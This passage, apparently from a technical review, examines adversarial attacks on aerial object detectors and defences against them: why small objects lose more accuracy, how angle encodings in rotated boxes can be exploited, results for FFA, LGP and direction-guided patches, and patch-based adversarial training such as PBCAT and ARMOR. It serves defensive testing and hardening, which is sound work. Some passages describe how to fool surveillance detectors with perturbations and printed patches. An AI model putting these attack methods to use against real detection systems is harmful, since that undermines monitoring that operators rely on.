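In points, large objects lose more. The class attack costs the hardened Faster R-CNN 18.5 points of AP_L but only 9.4 points of AP_S. However, AP_S starts at 15.0%, so it couldn't have lost 18.5 points. The order reverses if we divide each loss by the hardened detector's clean score:

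| Detector | Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Class | 63% | 54% | 45% |
| FCOS | Class | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| DN-DETR | Class | 58% | 48% | 46% |
| Faster R-CNN | Box | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| FCOS | Box | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| DN-DETR | Box | 34% | 25% | 16% |

Hardening has a similar effect even on clean images, where it lowers Faster R-CNN's AP by 38% for small objects and 23% for large ones.

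Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness for objects of a given size depends on its clean accuracy for that size, which is mostly right. The hardened Faster R-CNN keeps 49.5% of its overall AP under the class attack. If it kept the same share for small objects, AP_S would be 7.4% instead of 5.6%. Low clean accuracy therefore explains most of the low AP_S under attack, but not this gap of about 2 points.

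Aerial objects may lose even more accuracy than COCO's "small" objects, which Li and colleagues enlarged before they reached the network. They scaled each photograph until its shorter side was 800 pixels, so an object 32 pixels wide in a typical 640 by 480 pixel COCO photograph grew to 53 pixels. A 16-pixel car in an aerial tile stays at 16 pixels unless the developer enlarges the tile.

Small objects are also more vulnerable in detectors with no defence, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* computed an attack on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 with a budget of 10, then tested it on more than 20 undefended detectors. A Faster R-CNN with a different backbone lost 27% of its AP for small objects and 14% for large ones. Grounding DINO, a newer detector also trained on text, lost 12% for small objects and 1.5% for large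 ones. Newer detectors resisted the attack better overall, but their losses on small objects were often greater relative to their losses on large ones. The main exception was YOLOv3, which lost slightly more on large objects than on small ones when the attack was computed on YOLOv3 itself.

Evidence from overhead images is less precise. The 2023 study that adapted RobustDet to overhead images found lower accuracy for vehicles than for aircraft on UCAS-AOD, and attributed this to the vehicles' small size. Attacks also left several overlapping boxes around the same car. But cars also stand closer together than aircraft and have less distinctive outlines. Zhang and Wang list small objects among the failure cases of their hardened SSD and suggest that better detector designs may be necessary. They show example images of these failures but don't give scores by object size. Their SSD shrank every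 photograph to 300 by 300 pixels, which made small objects even smaller.

### Few pixels, surrounded by background

The linear approximation used earlier to compare attacks with noise suggests that small objects are more vulnerable than large ones to noise, but not to attacks. A car that fills a 16-pixel square has 256 pixels, while an aircraft that fills a 160-pixel square has 25,600. The evidence for an object grows with its number of pixels, n, and the effect of noise grows only with √n, so the ratio of evidence to noise is ten times higher for the aircraft. An attack's effect also grows with n, so under this approximation the two objects are equally vulnerable to it.

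The background could explain why small objects lose more accuracy. A detector uses an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, and a whole-image attacker can change both. If the detector's decision depends on a margin of 24 pixels on every side, the window around the car is 64 pixels wide and 94% background, while the window around the aircraft is 208 pixels wide and 41% background. The attacker therefore has much more influence over the car's detection than the aircraft's, relative to the evidence that each object provides.

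Some of the measured disadvantage may also come from sensitivity to noise in general. In the survey's tests, that version of Grounding DINO lost 2.5% of its mAP under random noise and 4.1% under the attack with the same budget. The survey doesn't report the noise results by object size, so it's unclear how much of the 12% loss on small objects random noise alone would have caused.

Having few pixels also makes an object harder to attack with a patch. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) suggests that too little of a small patch's signal may reach the network's later features. The accuracy lost on small objects under whole-image attacks is therefore a poor predictor of the loss under patch attacks.

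### Few feature cells

The network's downsampling leaves small objects with very few feature cells. At a stride of 8, meaning one feature cell for every 8 pixels in each direction, the 16-pixel car covers two by two cells. At a stride of 32 it covers only a quarter of one cell, and the rest of that cell covers tarmac or neighbouring objects. The 160-pixel aircraft covers 400 cells at a stride of 8 and 25 at a stride of 32. If an attack corrupts a single cell at a stride of 8, the car loses a quarter of its features and the aircraft loses 1/400.

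Many detectors address this by using feature maps at several strides and looking for small objects on the finest one. Li and colleagues suggest that such designs may not work properly under attack, and their results offer some support. Faster R-CNN and FCOS used several feature maps, while DN-DETR used only one. With ordinary training, Faster R-CNN's AP for small objects was 25% higher than DN-DETR's. After hardening, it was 20% higher on clean images and 6% higher under the class attack. FCOS's advantage over DN-DETR was 36% with ordinary training. After hardening, it was 31% on clean images and 21% under the class attack.

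The three detectors also differ in how they propose and classify objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feature maps. A cleaner test would harden the same detector with and without its finest feature map.

### Fine texture

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore patterns that small changes in pixel values can create or erase. An aircraft 160 pixels wide still has a large, clear outline, but a car 16 pixels long consists mostly of fine detail. If the car is 4.5 metres long, each pixel covers 28 centimetres, and a windscreen measuring 70 centimetres from front to back is only 2 or 3 pixels deep. A network that has learned to ignore details of that size may no longer distinguish a car from a skip or a shed.

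The larger drop in clean accuracy for small objects fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that hardening makes the detector worse at everything, especially at detecting difficult objects. Similarly, replacing Faster R-CNN's ordinary backbone with a robust one before hardening raised clean AP less for small objects (15%) than for large ones (28%). A backbone that has learned to rely on large shapes would have this effect.

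In another of Li and colleagues' comparisons, however, small objects gained more than large ones from more robust weights. Switching Faster R-CNN to the more robust of their two sets of ConvNeXt-T weights raised clean AP from 17.1% to 19.3% for small objects and from 45.4% to 46.8% for large ones. Under the class attack, small objects gained 21% and large ones 6%. Small objects should have gained the least if more robustness always meant less fine detail, so better adversarial training may keep some of the texture that poorer training discards.

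A developer should easily be able to test this cause more directly by blurring clean images slightly and comparing how much AP_S an ordinary detector and a hardened one lose. If the hardened detector has already stopped using fine texture, it should lose less.

### Few matching boxes in training

During training, many detectors compare each object with a grid of template boxes, called anchors, and learn to detect the object from the anchors that match it. An anchor commonly counts as a match if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose a car fills a 16-pixel square and the grid has 16-pixel anchors every 8 pixels. If an anchor lies exactly on the car, it is the only match, because its nearest neighbours have an IoU of 0.33. If the car's centre is midway between four anchor centres, each of those anchors has an IoU of 0.39 and none matches, although many detectors then train on the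 best one anyway.

Larger anchors usually sit on coarser grids but still match more often. With 160-pixel anchors every 32 pixels, an aircraft centred on one of them matches five. Disturbing the aircraft therefore raises the total loss over all matched boxes more than disturbing the car does, so an attack that maximises this loss gives the detector less training against attacks on the car. Chen and colleagues, who developed Det-AdvProp, note that far fewer anchors cover objects, whatever their size, than cover background. They suggest this as a probable reason why one of their training attacks had little effect.

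DN-DETR partly tests whether matching explains the greater loss on small objects, because it pairs every object with one slot regardless of size. Under the class attack, it still loses 58% of its AP for small objects and 46% for large ones. This 11-point gap is smaller than Faster R-CNN's 17-point gap, so matching may contribute, but it can't explain the whole difference.

### Small shifts that cost much IoU

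The geometry makes box errors look like an especially strong cause. If a predicted box has the same size as a square true box of side s but lies a distance d to one side, the two share an area of s(s − d) and together cover s(s + d). Their IoU is therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{s-d}{s+d}$$

A 6-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.45 for the 16-pixel car and 0.93 for the 160-pixel aircraft. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the car's box counts as a false alarm and the car as missed, while the aircraft's box is still almost perfect. A box fails this threshold when it shifts by more than a third of its width, which is 5.3 pixels for the car and 53 for the aircraft.

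But this explains the loss only if attacks shift small and large boxes by the same number of pixels. Most detectors predict a box's offset as a fraction of the size of an anchor or proposed box. If an attack changes that fraction by 0.1, the car's box moves 1.6 pixels and the aircraft's moves 16, so the IoU is 0.82 for both.

Li and colleagues' box attack comes closest to testing whether small shifts in a box hurt small objects more. It removes 35% of Faster R-CNN's AP for small objects and 32% for large ones, so size hardly matters. The difference is only slightly larger for FCOS. But DN-DETR loses 34% for small objects and 16% for large ones, perhaps because its single coarse feature map causes errors of a fixed size in pixels. Small shifts may therefore matter in some designs, but in Faster R-CNN and FCOS, small objects lose more than large ones mainly under the class attack.

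### How to separate the causes

A developer can separate the effect of size from that of appearance by varying the size of the same objects, which comparing cars with aircraft can't do. One set of images would show aircraft at 160 pixels, and a second would show the same aircraft shrunk to 16 pixels. A third would shrink them to 16 pixels and enlarge them back to 160, which removes detail but leaves them covering as many feature cells as in the first set. The developer would train one detector on all three sets, then attack the images after any resizing, with the same budget for each set.

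If the enlarged aircraft are detected almost as well under attack as the originals, the number of feature cells is probably the main problem, and enlarging tiles should help. If they are detected as poorly as the small ones, the problem is missing detail, which only a better camera or a lower flight would supply. The developer should also compare scores without an attack, because the blur alone may make the enlarged aircraft harder to recognise.

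### What the remedies cost

There is little research on hardening detectors for small objects in particular. In 2024, the survey reported no known work specifically on adversarial attacks against small objects or defenses against them. Li and colleagues leave adversarial training designed for small objects to future work. Most of the available remedies come from ordinary detection, which assumes no attacker.

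| Remedy | Main cost | Tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge each tile to twice its width and height | Four times the computation | Only indirectly, with mixed results |
| Add a feature map at a stride of 4 | Four times as many cells as at a stride of 8 | Only in comparisons of different detectors |
| Overlap tiles by half | About 2.6 times as many tiles as with the standard overlap | Apparently not |
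| Weight the loss by object size | Possibly lower accuracy on large objects | Only weighting by class |
| Use a smaller training budget around small objects | Weaker protection for those objects | Apparently not |

Enlarging a tile gives the 16-pixel car four by four cells at a stride of 8, but it adds no new detail. Li and colleagues credit higher input resolution for Faster R-CNN gaining more than SSD from a robust backbone. But in Zhang and Wang's tests, a hardened YOLOv3 with 416-pixel inputs did no better than a hardened SSD with 300-pixel inputs. YOLOv3 scored 27.6% mAP against SSD's 28.5% under one attack, and 44.3% against 44.9% under another. Both comparisons are between different detectors, so neither isolates the effect of resolution. Anyone who tests this remedy should attack the image before it is enlarged, as a real attacker would, and compute the gradient through the enlargement.

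A finer feature map draws on earlier layers of the backbone. This could help against attacks if, as Li and colleagues suggest, perturbations grow as they pass through the network. But early layers also carry less information about what an object is, and most of the extra cells cover background, where each can produce a false alarm.

Increasing the overlap between tiles probably helps least. The standard 200-pixel overlap already ensures that every small car appears whole in at least one tile. More overlap lets the detector process the car again at a different position on the grid, but an attacker who alters the whole scene can optimize against both views at once.

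Weighting the loss by object size takes almost no extra computation, but the usual version could reduce the weight on small objects in aerial images. Suppose small and large objects receive equal total weight, much as classes do in CWAT. The small objects' share of the weight would rise from 20% to 50% in a street photograph with two small objects and eight large ones, but fall from 90% to 50% in an aerial tile with 90 small cars and 10 large aircraft. Such tiles are common. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks* cites an estimate that small targets make up about 60% of the objects in remote-sensing images. It would be safer to divide each object's loss by the number of boxes that match it, so that a car with one match counts as much as an aircraft with five.

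Training with a smaller budget around small objects, such as 2 on and near cars and 8 elsewhere, might preserve more of the objects' texture. A real attacker would not keep to the smaller budget, so the final test has to use 8 everywhere. The detector would probably do better on clean images and worse under attack, which might suit an operator who considers attacks unlikely.

Another approach limits how much any change in the input can alter the network's output. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds SSD so that most of its layers cannot amplify a perturbation. Combined with adversarial training, this raised mAP on PASCAL VOC by up to 15 points over an adversarially trained SSD, under attacks not used to train either detector. The mAP is measured at an IoU of 0.5 over objects of all sizes, so the gain for small objects may be larger or smaller.

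The type of budget in these tests also affects small objects. Lébé and colleagues limit the square root of the sum of all squared changes, instead of the largest change to any one pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 2, an attacker who uses all of it on the 16-pixel car can change each colour value by about 18 on the usual 0–255 scale. Spread over the 160-pixel aircraft, the same budget allows a change of only 1.8. Scores by size under this kind of budget are therefore not comparable with Li and colleagues' results.

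Using a more robust backbone is the best-supported way to improve accuracy on small objects under attack, although it isn't designed for them. When Li and colleagues replaced a robust ResNet-50 with the more robust of two ConvNeXt-T backbones, AP for small objects under the class attack rose from 5.6% to 7.4% in Faster R-CNN, from 6.4% to 8.6% in FCOS and from 5.3% to 7.1in DN-DETR. These gains of about a third are proportionally slightly larger than those for large objects. Making the backbone deeper and the heads smaller changed the scores for small objects by less than half a point, and lowered them in DN-DETR. Even the best of these detectors reaches only 9.0% AP on small objects under attack, so an operator who needs to find cars can't assume that hardening has made the detector reliable enough.

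## Attacks on rotated boxes and training against them

Oriented boxes have an angle, which gives an attacker one more number to corrupt than upright boxes do. For a long object, a small angle error is enough to turn a correct detection into a miss. However, published attacks on oriented detectors concentrate on class, position and size, and there seems to be no published test of adversarial training with an angle loss.

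### What an angle error costs

Suppose a detector predicts an object's centre, length and width correctly but gets the angle wrong by 15 degrees. If the object is a storage tank with a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the predicted and true boxes share about 360 square pixels and together cover 440, so the IoU is 0.82. If it is a ship with a box of 80 by 10 pixels, the boxes overlap in a parallelogram of 10²/sin 15°, or about 386 square pixels, and together cover 1,214, so the IoU is only 0.32. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the tank counts as detected but the ship counts as missed.

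| Length to width | IoU with a 15-degree error | Error that lowers IoU to 0.5 | Error that lowers IoU to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.82 | None does | 26° |
| 2:1 | 0.76 | 47° | 16° |
| 4:1 | 0.59 | 20° | 8° |
| 8:1 | 0.32 | 10° | 4° |

A square box keeps an IoU of at least 0.71 at any rotation, so an attacker who changes only the angle cannot push the tank's IoU below the 0.5 threshold. Rotating the ship's box by 10 degrees is enough to push its IoU below that threshold.

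When a ship's box is crooked, AP exaggerates the harm to a human analyst, who would still see the box across the ship. The error matters more for software that uses the box to estimate the ship's heading or size. Testers should therefore count crooked boxes separately from ships with no box.

### How detectors encode the angle, and what an attacker can do with it

The simplest encoding adds a single number for the angle to the centre, width and height. This causes problems at the edge of the angle range. If angles run from −90 to 90 degrees, ships at 89 and −89 degrees differ by only 2 degrees, but an ordinary loss on the angle computes a difference of 178. Some detectors use a range of only 90 degrees, so the width and height also swap places at the edge. *RMK RetinaNet* (2026) still lists unstable angle predictions near the edge among the unsolved problems of oriented detection.

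The jump can misdirect attacks as well as training. Suppose a ship lies at 85 degrees. The angle loss is largest for a prediction of −90 degrees, but that box is only 5 degrees off and has an IoU of about 0.70. The most harmful prediction is −5 degrees, which puts the box perpendicular to the ship, but its loss is only about half as large. An attack that maximizes the angle loss may therefore do little damage, making the detector look more robust than it is.

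Nearly square objects cause a similar problem when the detector measures the angle from the longer side. If a storage tank's box changes from 20.1 by 20 pixels to 20 by 20.1, its angle jumps by 90 degrees although the box is almost the same. In a tile full of storage tanks, an attack on the angle loss could use most of its budget on these harmless flips.

Circular smooth label (CSL) avoids the edge of the angle range by treating the angle as a class, for example one of 180 classes that each cover 1 degree. The attacker then raises a classification loss. A strict classification loss would treat a prediction in the next class as completely wrong, even though the box turns by only 1 degree. CSL's smoothed labels give partial credit to neighbouring angles, including those across the edge, so an attack has to turn the box further to raise the loss as much.

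A third approach predicts corner points. Gliding Vertex starts from the upright rectangle around the object and predicts how far along each side the object's corner lies. Ding, Zhou and colleagues use a similar encoding in their transformer, with an outer rectangle and two corner offsets. These methods have no separate angle to attack, but the box can be sensitive to small changes in the offsets. For the 80-by-10 ship at 45 degrees, the outer rectangle is a square about 64 pixels wide, and each of the ship's corners lies 7 pixels from a corner of that square. Moving the offsets by those 7 pixels shrinks the box to a line. Gliding Vertex's offsets also jump when an almost horizontal box tilts slightly the other way, because the corner moves to the opposite end of the side.

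The fourth approach turns each box into a Gaussian, an elliptical cloud with the box's centre, proportions and direction, and compares the clouds. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes the two best-known versions. GWD measures the Wasserstein distance between the clouds, and KLD measures their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which does not depend on the object's scale. If two boxes have the same centre and size, with length-to-width ratio r and an angle error δ, the divergence works out as

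$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r-\tfrac{1}{r}\right)^2\sin^2\delta$$

With an angle error of 15 degrees, D is about 2.1 for the ship and zero for the square tank. D is largest when the box lies at right angles to the object, and it does not jump at the edge of the angle range. An attack on D therefore concentrates on long objects, where a wrong angle does the most harm. However, a square's Gaussian is the same at every angle, as *Enhancing Rotated Object Detection via Anisotropic Gaussian Bounding Box and Bhattacharyya Distance* (2025) illustrates, so neither training nor an attack can use D to turn a square box.

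The most direct attack would target IoU itself. *Category-Aware Dynamic Label Assignment with High-Quality Oriented Proposal* (2024) treats the IoU of oriented boxes as having no usable gradient, so an attacker may need an approximation such as the Gaussian one.

The choice of encoding greatly affects detection accuracy for ships even without an attack. *Theoretically Achieving Continuous Representation of Oriented Bounding Boxes* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COBB, a nine-number encoding with no jumps, and compares it with two others on Faster R-CNN. On the ships of HRSC2016, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.75 was 31.6% for the direct angle, 58.5% for Gliding Vertex and 72.3% for the better version of COBB. At a threshold of 0.5, the scores were 83.3%, 92.2% and 92.7%.

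More accurate angle predictions could leave more room for error under attack. If a ship's predicted angle is already off by 6 degrees on a clean image, an attacker needs to add only 4 more to reach the 10-degree limit. But Xiao and colleagues did not test any attacks, and an encoding without jumps might give an attacker smoother gradients to follow.

### Seven rotated detectors under attack

The broadest published tests of oriented detectors use two attacks, LGP and FFA. Both change the image mainly on and around the objects, and they use penalties rather than a fixed perturbation budget to keep the changes hard to see.

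Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FFA*, attacked seven detectors on 1,500 tiles from DOTA. All seven used some form of the ResNet-50 backbone. FFA first selects the detector's most confident boxes. It then changes the pixels inside them so that the backbone's early features resemble those of a background image, which the researchers made by superimposing ten training images. Two further losses push the predicted class towards background and the box's centre away from the true one. The preprint of *FFA* gives the settings as 50 steps and a confidence cut-off of 0.75. These are the mAP scores at an IoU of 0.5:

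| Detector | Clean | Attack computed on the same detector | Attack computed on Oriented R-CNN | Attack computed on ReDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | 84.1% | 3.3% | (the source) | 50.2% |
| Gliding Vertex | 80.9% | 21.6% | 14.2% | 50.6% |
| RoI Transformer | 87.4% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 53.0% |
| ReDet | 83.5% | 19.6% | 30.2% | (the source) |
| S²A-Net | 81.0% | 4.5% | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 78.9% | 8.5% | 19.1% | 59.7% |
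| Rotated FCOS | 77.6% | 9.2% | 19.8% | 56.2% |

Undefended oriented detectors are thus about as fragile as upright ones. Gliding Vertex seems to resist the white-box attack computed on it fairly well, but the attack computed on Oriented R-CNN does more damage to it, so the white-box attack cannot have found the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues report that FFA is stronger than LGP, which left Oriented R-CNN with 4.1% in the same test. But by their own measure, FFA's changes were also more visible on all seven detectors, which may explain some of its advantage.

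*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LGP and also reports results for PGD with fixed budgets on an undefended Oriented R-CNN. With a budget of 8, attacking the class scores cut mAP on DOTA from 83.3% to 14.3%, and attacking the box positions cut it to 10.0%. The box attack reduced mAP to 50.7% with a budget of 1 and to 30.3% with a budget of 2. A developer can use these figures to check that an attack on an oriented detector works before testing a defence.

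They also added LGP's losses one at a time. Attacking only the class left Oriented R-CNN with 21.6%. Adding a loss that pushes each box towards three times its width and height lowered this to 10.9%, and adding a third loss on the box's position and IoU lowered it to 10.5%. The size loss leaves the angle unchanged, so the angle enters LGP only through the IoU. FFA's box loss uses only the distance between centres. Neither study therefore measures how much an attacker could gain by attacking the angle directly.

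### Relabelling objects instead of hiding them

An attacker can also change an object's predicted label while keeping its box close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues tested a targeted version of FFA that does this by making each object's features resemble those of another class, such as a running track or a basketball court. They used 1,000 aircraft images and 1,000 car images from UCAS-AOD.

On clean aircraft images, Oriented R-CNN scored 90.1% mAP and returned 3,505 boxes. After the attack, its mAP fell to 18.7%, and it returned 2,876 boxes labelled as running tracks with an IoU of at least 0.75. Rotated RetinaNet fell further, from 89.1% to 1.2%. Cars were slightly harder to relabel as running tracks, with Oriented R-CNN falling from 81.5% to 20.2%.

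Targeted attacks transferred less well. Zhu and colleagues computed the attacks on Oriented R-CNN and tested them on five other detectors. Those detectors' mAP was between 34% and 46% when the attack aimed to make them label aircraft as basketball courts, and between 61% and 66% when it aimed to make them label cars as running tracks.

*Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* (2024) studies targeted attacks on eleven detectors, using DIOR and DOTA, and extends the attacks to oriented detection and patches. A detector makes many raw predictions for each object before NMS, so if an attacker relabels only some of them, NMS may keep one that still has the right label. The method scores each prediction by its quality and by how hard it is to change, then uses these scores to weight the attack. The paper reports that this works better than treating all selected predictions alike, including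 on oriented detectors.

Training against angle errors would do little to stop these attacks, because they succeed without changing the box. An operator worried about decoys or mislabelled aircraft needs to include a targeted class attack in the test.

### Patches that turn with the vehicle

Printed patches also have a direction, so one computed to lie along a car's roof with one end towards the bonnet may work less well sideways or back to front. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *DGA* that earlier attacks assumed a fixed alignment between the patch and the camera. This assumption often fails outdoors because a drone can approach from any direction.

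DGA (direction-guided attack) instead fixes the patch's angle relative to the car, rotating and scaling the patch with each car during training. Three losses lower the detector's confidence, keep the colours printable and smooth the pattern. A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so ordinary oriented boxes don't distinguish a car's front from its back, and half the patches could end up back to front.

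The researchers therefore built SJTU-4K, a drone dataset that labels each car's direction over the full 360 degrees. They filmed 20 scenes on a university campus from nine heights between 20 and 120 metres. They cut the pictures into 10,260 training tiles with 57,172 cars and 6,345 test tiles with 19,969 cars. They also tested printed patches on scale models and at full size, and report that DGA outperformed earlier attacks.

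Tests of drone detectors should follow the same procedure, keeping the patch fixed to the car while varying the camera's direction. If every patch is pasted upright in the image, the patch's angle on the roof changes from car to car, which may weaken the attack and make the detector seem more robust than it is.

### Adding the angle to adversarial training

Neither Ci and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues appear to have included an angle loss when they trained detectors on overhead images. The procedure below is therefore an extrapolation from results on upright boxes, and nobody appears to have tested it.

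Plain adversarial training on the total loss is again the sensible start. For an oriented detector with a separate angle term, that loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + w_{\text{box}}L_{\text{box}} + w_{\text{ang}}L_{\text{ang}}$$

A detector that encodes boxes as corners or Gaussians has no separate angle term, because its box loss already covers the angle.

1. **Start from a robust backbone.** Nothing about oriented boxes changes the reasons for using an adversarially trained ImageNet backbone with a low learning rate.
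2. **Choose an angle loss for the attack.** It need not be the loss that trains the weights. The Gaussian divergence D is a good candidate because it has no jump and ignores squares. When the IoU reaches 0.5, D is between about 0.6 and 0.9 for objects from two to eight times as long as wide. Capping each object's D at 1 would therefore stop the attack from turning boxes that have already failed. D is flat at an error of zero, so the attack needs a random start.
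3. **Balance the gradients.** As with the class and box losses, the term with the largest gradient can dominate the attack. Units alone can cause this, since a simple angle loss is 57 times larger in degrees than in radians. The developer should measure each loss's average gradient over the pixels of a few hundred images and adjust the weights in the attack until the three are similar.
4. **Attack each loss separately as a check.** If the angle attack lowers accuracy more than the attack on the total, the developer can add it to the choice between class and box attacks that Zhang and Wang's method makes for each image. With one-step attacks, a third loss raises the cost from seven passes through the network to nine.
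5. **Report results by shape.** The test should give missed objects and AP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, separately for nearly square objects and for those more than four times as long as wide.

The loss weights that developers use for ordinary training are a poor guide to step 3, because they are meant to make the detector accurate on clean images and don't show which loss an attacker can raise most easily. *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2026), for example, gives separate weights of this kind to its angle, box, centre and class losses.

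It is unclear how much an angle term would help. In tests by Li, Chen and Hu on everyday photographs, hardened detectors resisted box attacks much better than class attacks, which suggests that the class loss would remain the weak point. The box attack did more damage than the class attack on the undefended Oriented R-CNN, but the same was true of an undefended Faster R-CNN with upright boxes, so the difference may come more from hardening than from orientation. Ships, long lorries and bridges are the most likely to benefit, because turning their boxes only slightly makes detection fail. An angle term probably wouldn't help with storage tanks and roundabouts.

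### Rotated training images and rotation-aware backbones

Rotating the training images at random takes little compute and gives the detector examples of each class at every angle. It should help most where the original images show a class facing mainly in a few directions, such as ships moored along one quay. Rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees mixes neighbouring pixels, which can blur a faint perturbation and weaken the attack. The developer should therefore rotate the clean image first, then compute the attack on the rotated image.

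Another option is to train the detector to predict consistent angles. *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning* penalises the detector if rotating an image by a known angle does not rotate the predicted boxes by the same angle, or if flipping the image does not reverse the sign of the predicted angle. The same penalty could be applied to attacked images, but processing the rotated or flipped copy adds computation, and the penalty only helps if the predictions are correct as well as consistent.

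Rotation-equivariant backbones build this behaviour into the network, so that turning the image turns the features in the same way. ReDet was the first oriented detector to use one, according to *Fourier Angle Alignment*. It did best in He and colleagues' tests with noise, blur and weather, but the FFA attack cut its mAP from 83.5% to 19.6%, close to the results for Gliding Vertex and RoI Transformer. Even that remaining accuracy may overstate its robustness. LGP left ReDet with 22.0% and RoI Transformer with 20.8%, but RoI Transformer fell to 9.0% when Li, Xu and colleagues attacked more predictions per object. They did not report the same test for ReDet.

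ReDet does resist transferred attacks better. Averaged over the six other source detectors, FFA left it with 47% mAP, compared with 36% to 39% for the others. This is probably because FFA works by changing backbone features and ReDet's backbone is unusual. The difference in backbones would not hinder an attacker who had a copy of ReDet or of another detector with the same backbone.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little protection from equivariance. If a network is exactly equivariant, a perturbation that hides a ship will still hide it when the image and perturbation are rotated together, so an attacker can reuse one pattern at every angle. Learning to resist an attack at one angle also covers the others. Equivariance might therefore make adversarial training more efficient without making detectors that lack it any safer.

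Public robust ImageNet weights are for ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. An equivariant backbone arranges its weights differently, so a developer would probably have to repeat the adversarial training on ImageNet. Training a detector with an ordinary robust backbone on rotated images would take less compute, and the result would show whether the equivariant backbone is worth the extra training.

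## Training against printed patches with few labelled images

An operator with a camera at a new site may have only a few hundred labelled images of it, which is very little for training a detector to resist printed patches. The best-documented method for this situation is ARMOR (Wang et al., August 2026), which puts random patterns on cars during training and blacks out the ground around them. On one street, it more than quadrupled a fine-tuned detector's confidence in detecting cars with an adaptive patch, but made the detector worse at finding moving cars.

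### Why resisting faint changes may not stop a patch

Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training needs only a small change to cover patches:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \beta} L(\theta,\, x_i+M_i\odot\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The mask $M_i$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and β is the largest change allowed inside the patch. If the mask covers the whole image and β is 8, the formula reduces to the original. For a printed patch, the mask covers a small area and β can be as high as 255. Training against faint changes never moves a pixel value by more than 8, so the network is never trained on a roof pattern that changes values by 100 or more.

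Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found early evidence of this mismatch. They trained face classifiers on PGD attacks, then attacked them with patterned eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. Even the most robust classifier fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks. Classifiers for stop signs fell below 50% when the attacker added stickers. The same classifiers resisted faint changes much better, so the training had worked only against the attack it used.

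Detectors are less predictable. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, attacked three detectors with white-box patches on people in ground-level photographs. They compared ordinary training, Li, Chen and Hu's recipe for whole-image attacks, and PBCAT, their own method, which trains on patches and faint changes together. These are the AP50 scores under attack:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Whole-image training | PBCAT |
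|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| FCOS | 53.9% | 29.9% | 58.0% |
| DN-DETR | 2.4% | 23.5% | 56.3% |

Whole-image training made Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR more robust to patches but made FCOS much less so.

### Optimized patches or random ones

The most direct way to train against patches is to optimize new ones as the detector learns. This takes more computation, and the detector may learn to resist only the kind of patch it has trained on. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on optimized square patches alone, it scored 35.4% under attack, slightly less than with ordinary training. Adding faint changes to the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8%.

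The remaining gain came from choosing which pixels to attack. PBCAT places a square at a random position in each object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares and attacks only the half with the largest gradients. If the box is square, the attacked area covers 8% of it. Larger patches can make training worse. In a version with 16 smaller squares, doubling the patch's width lowered the score from 78.3% to 63.4%, perhaps because the patch hid too much of the person. Large patches may be especially harmful when training on cars in aerial images, since a roof patch can hide most of the few details the camera recorded.

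Training with random patches doesn't require running an attack. The developer fills a rectangle with random pixel values, pastes it on the object and trains the detector to find the object anyway. This should help if most of an adversarial patch's damage comes from covering part of the object with something unfamiliar. But random patches don't train the detector to resist the specific patterns that an attacker would search for.

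The most useful comparison of random and optimized patches comes from infrared images of people. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned YOLOv5 on only 1,169 images. They tried each kind of patch with and without requiring the detector to report patches as a separate class. The attack in the table is AdvPatch, a patch optimized to hide people.

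| Patches in training | Separate "patch" class | AP50, clean | AP50, AdvPatch | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 92.0% | 20.7% | 1 |
| Random | No | 91.9% | 50.9% | 1 |
| Random | Yes | 93.6% | 79.0% | 1 |
| Optimized | No | 92.6% | 81.3% | 5 |
| Optimized | Yes | 94.0% | 76.4% | 5 |

Training with random patches took a fifth of the time and worked about as well as training with optimized ones, but only when the detector also learned to report patches. Infrared images contain less texture than optical ones, so the result may not hold for aerial photographs.

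The variety of patches also seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues report that their dataset, which contains many kinds of patches, can raise the AP50 of existing defences by 15.09%.

### How ARMOR trains a detector

ARMOR combines random patches with a third kind of training data, images without their backgrounds. Wang and colleagues started from a YOLOv3 that had already learned to find cars from COWC, so the 780 labelled pictures of the street only had to adapt it to the site. They made ten copies of each picture and added simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves or a change of light to some of them. This gives about 7,800 training images, though they still show one street. Training then has three phases:

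1. **Ordinary fine-tuning.** The detector learns what cars look like from this camera.
2. **Masked backgrounds.** Every pixel outside the labelled boxes turns black, and each car gets a patch of random pixels at the centre of its box. The random pixels change in every pass through the training set.
3. **Mixed training.** The detector trains on masked images and the original ones together.

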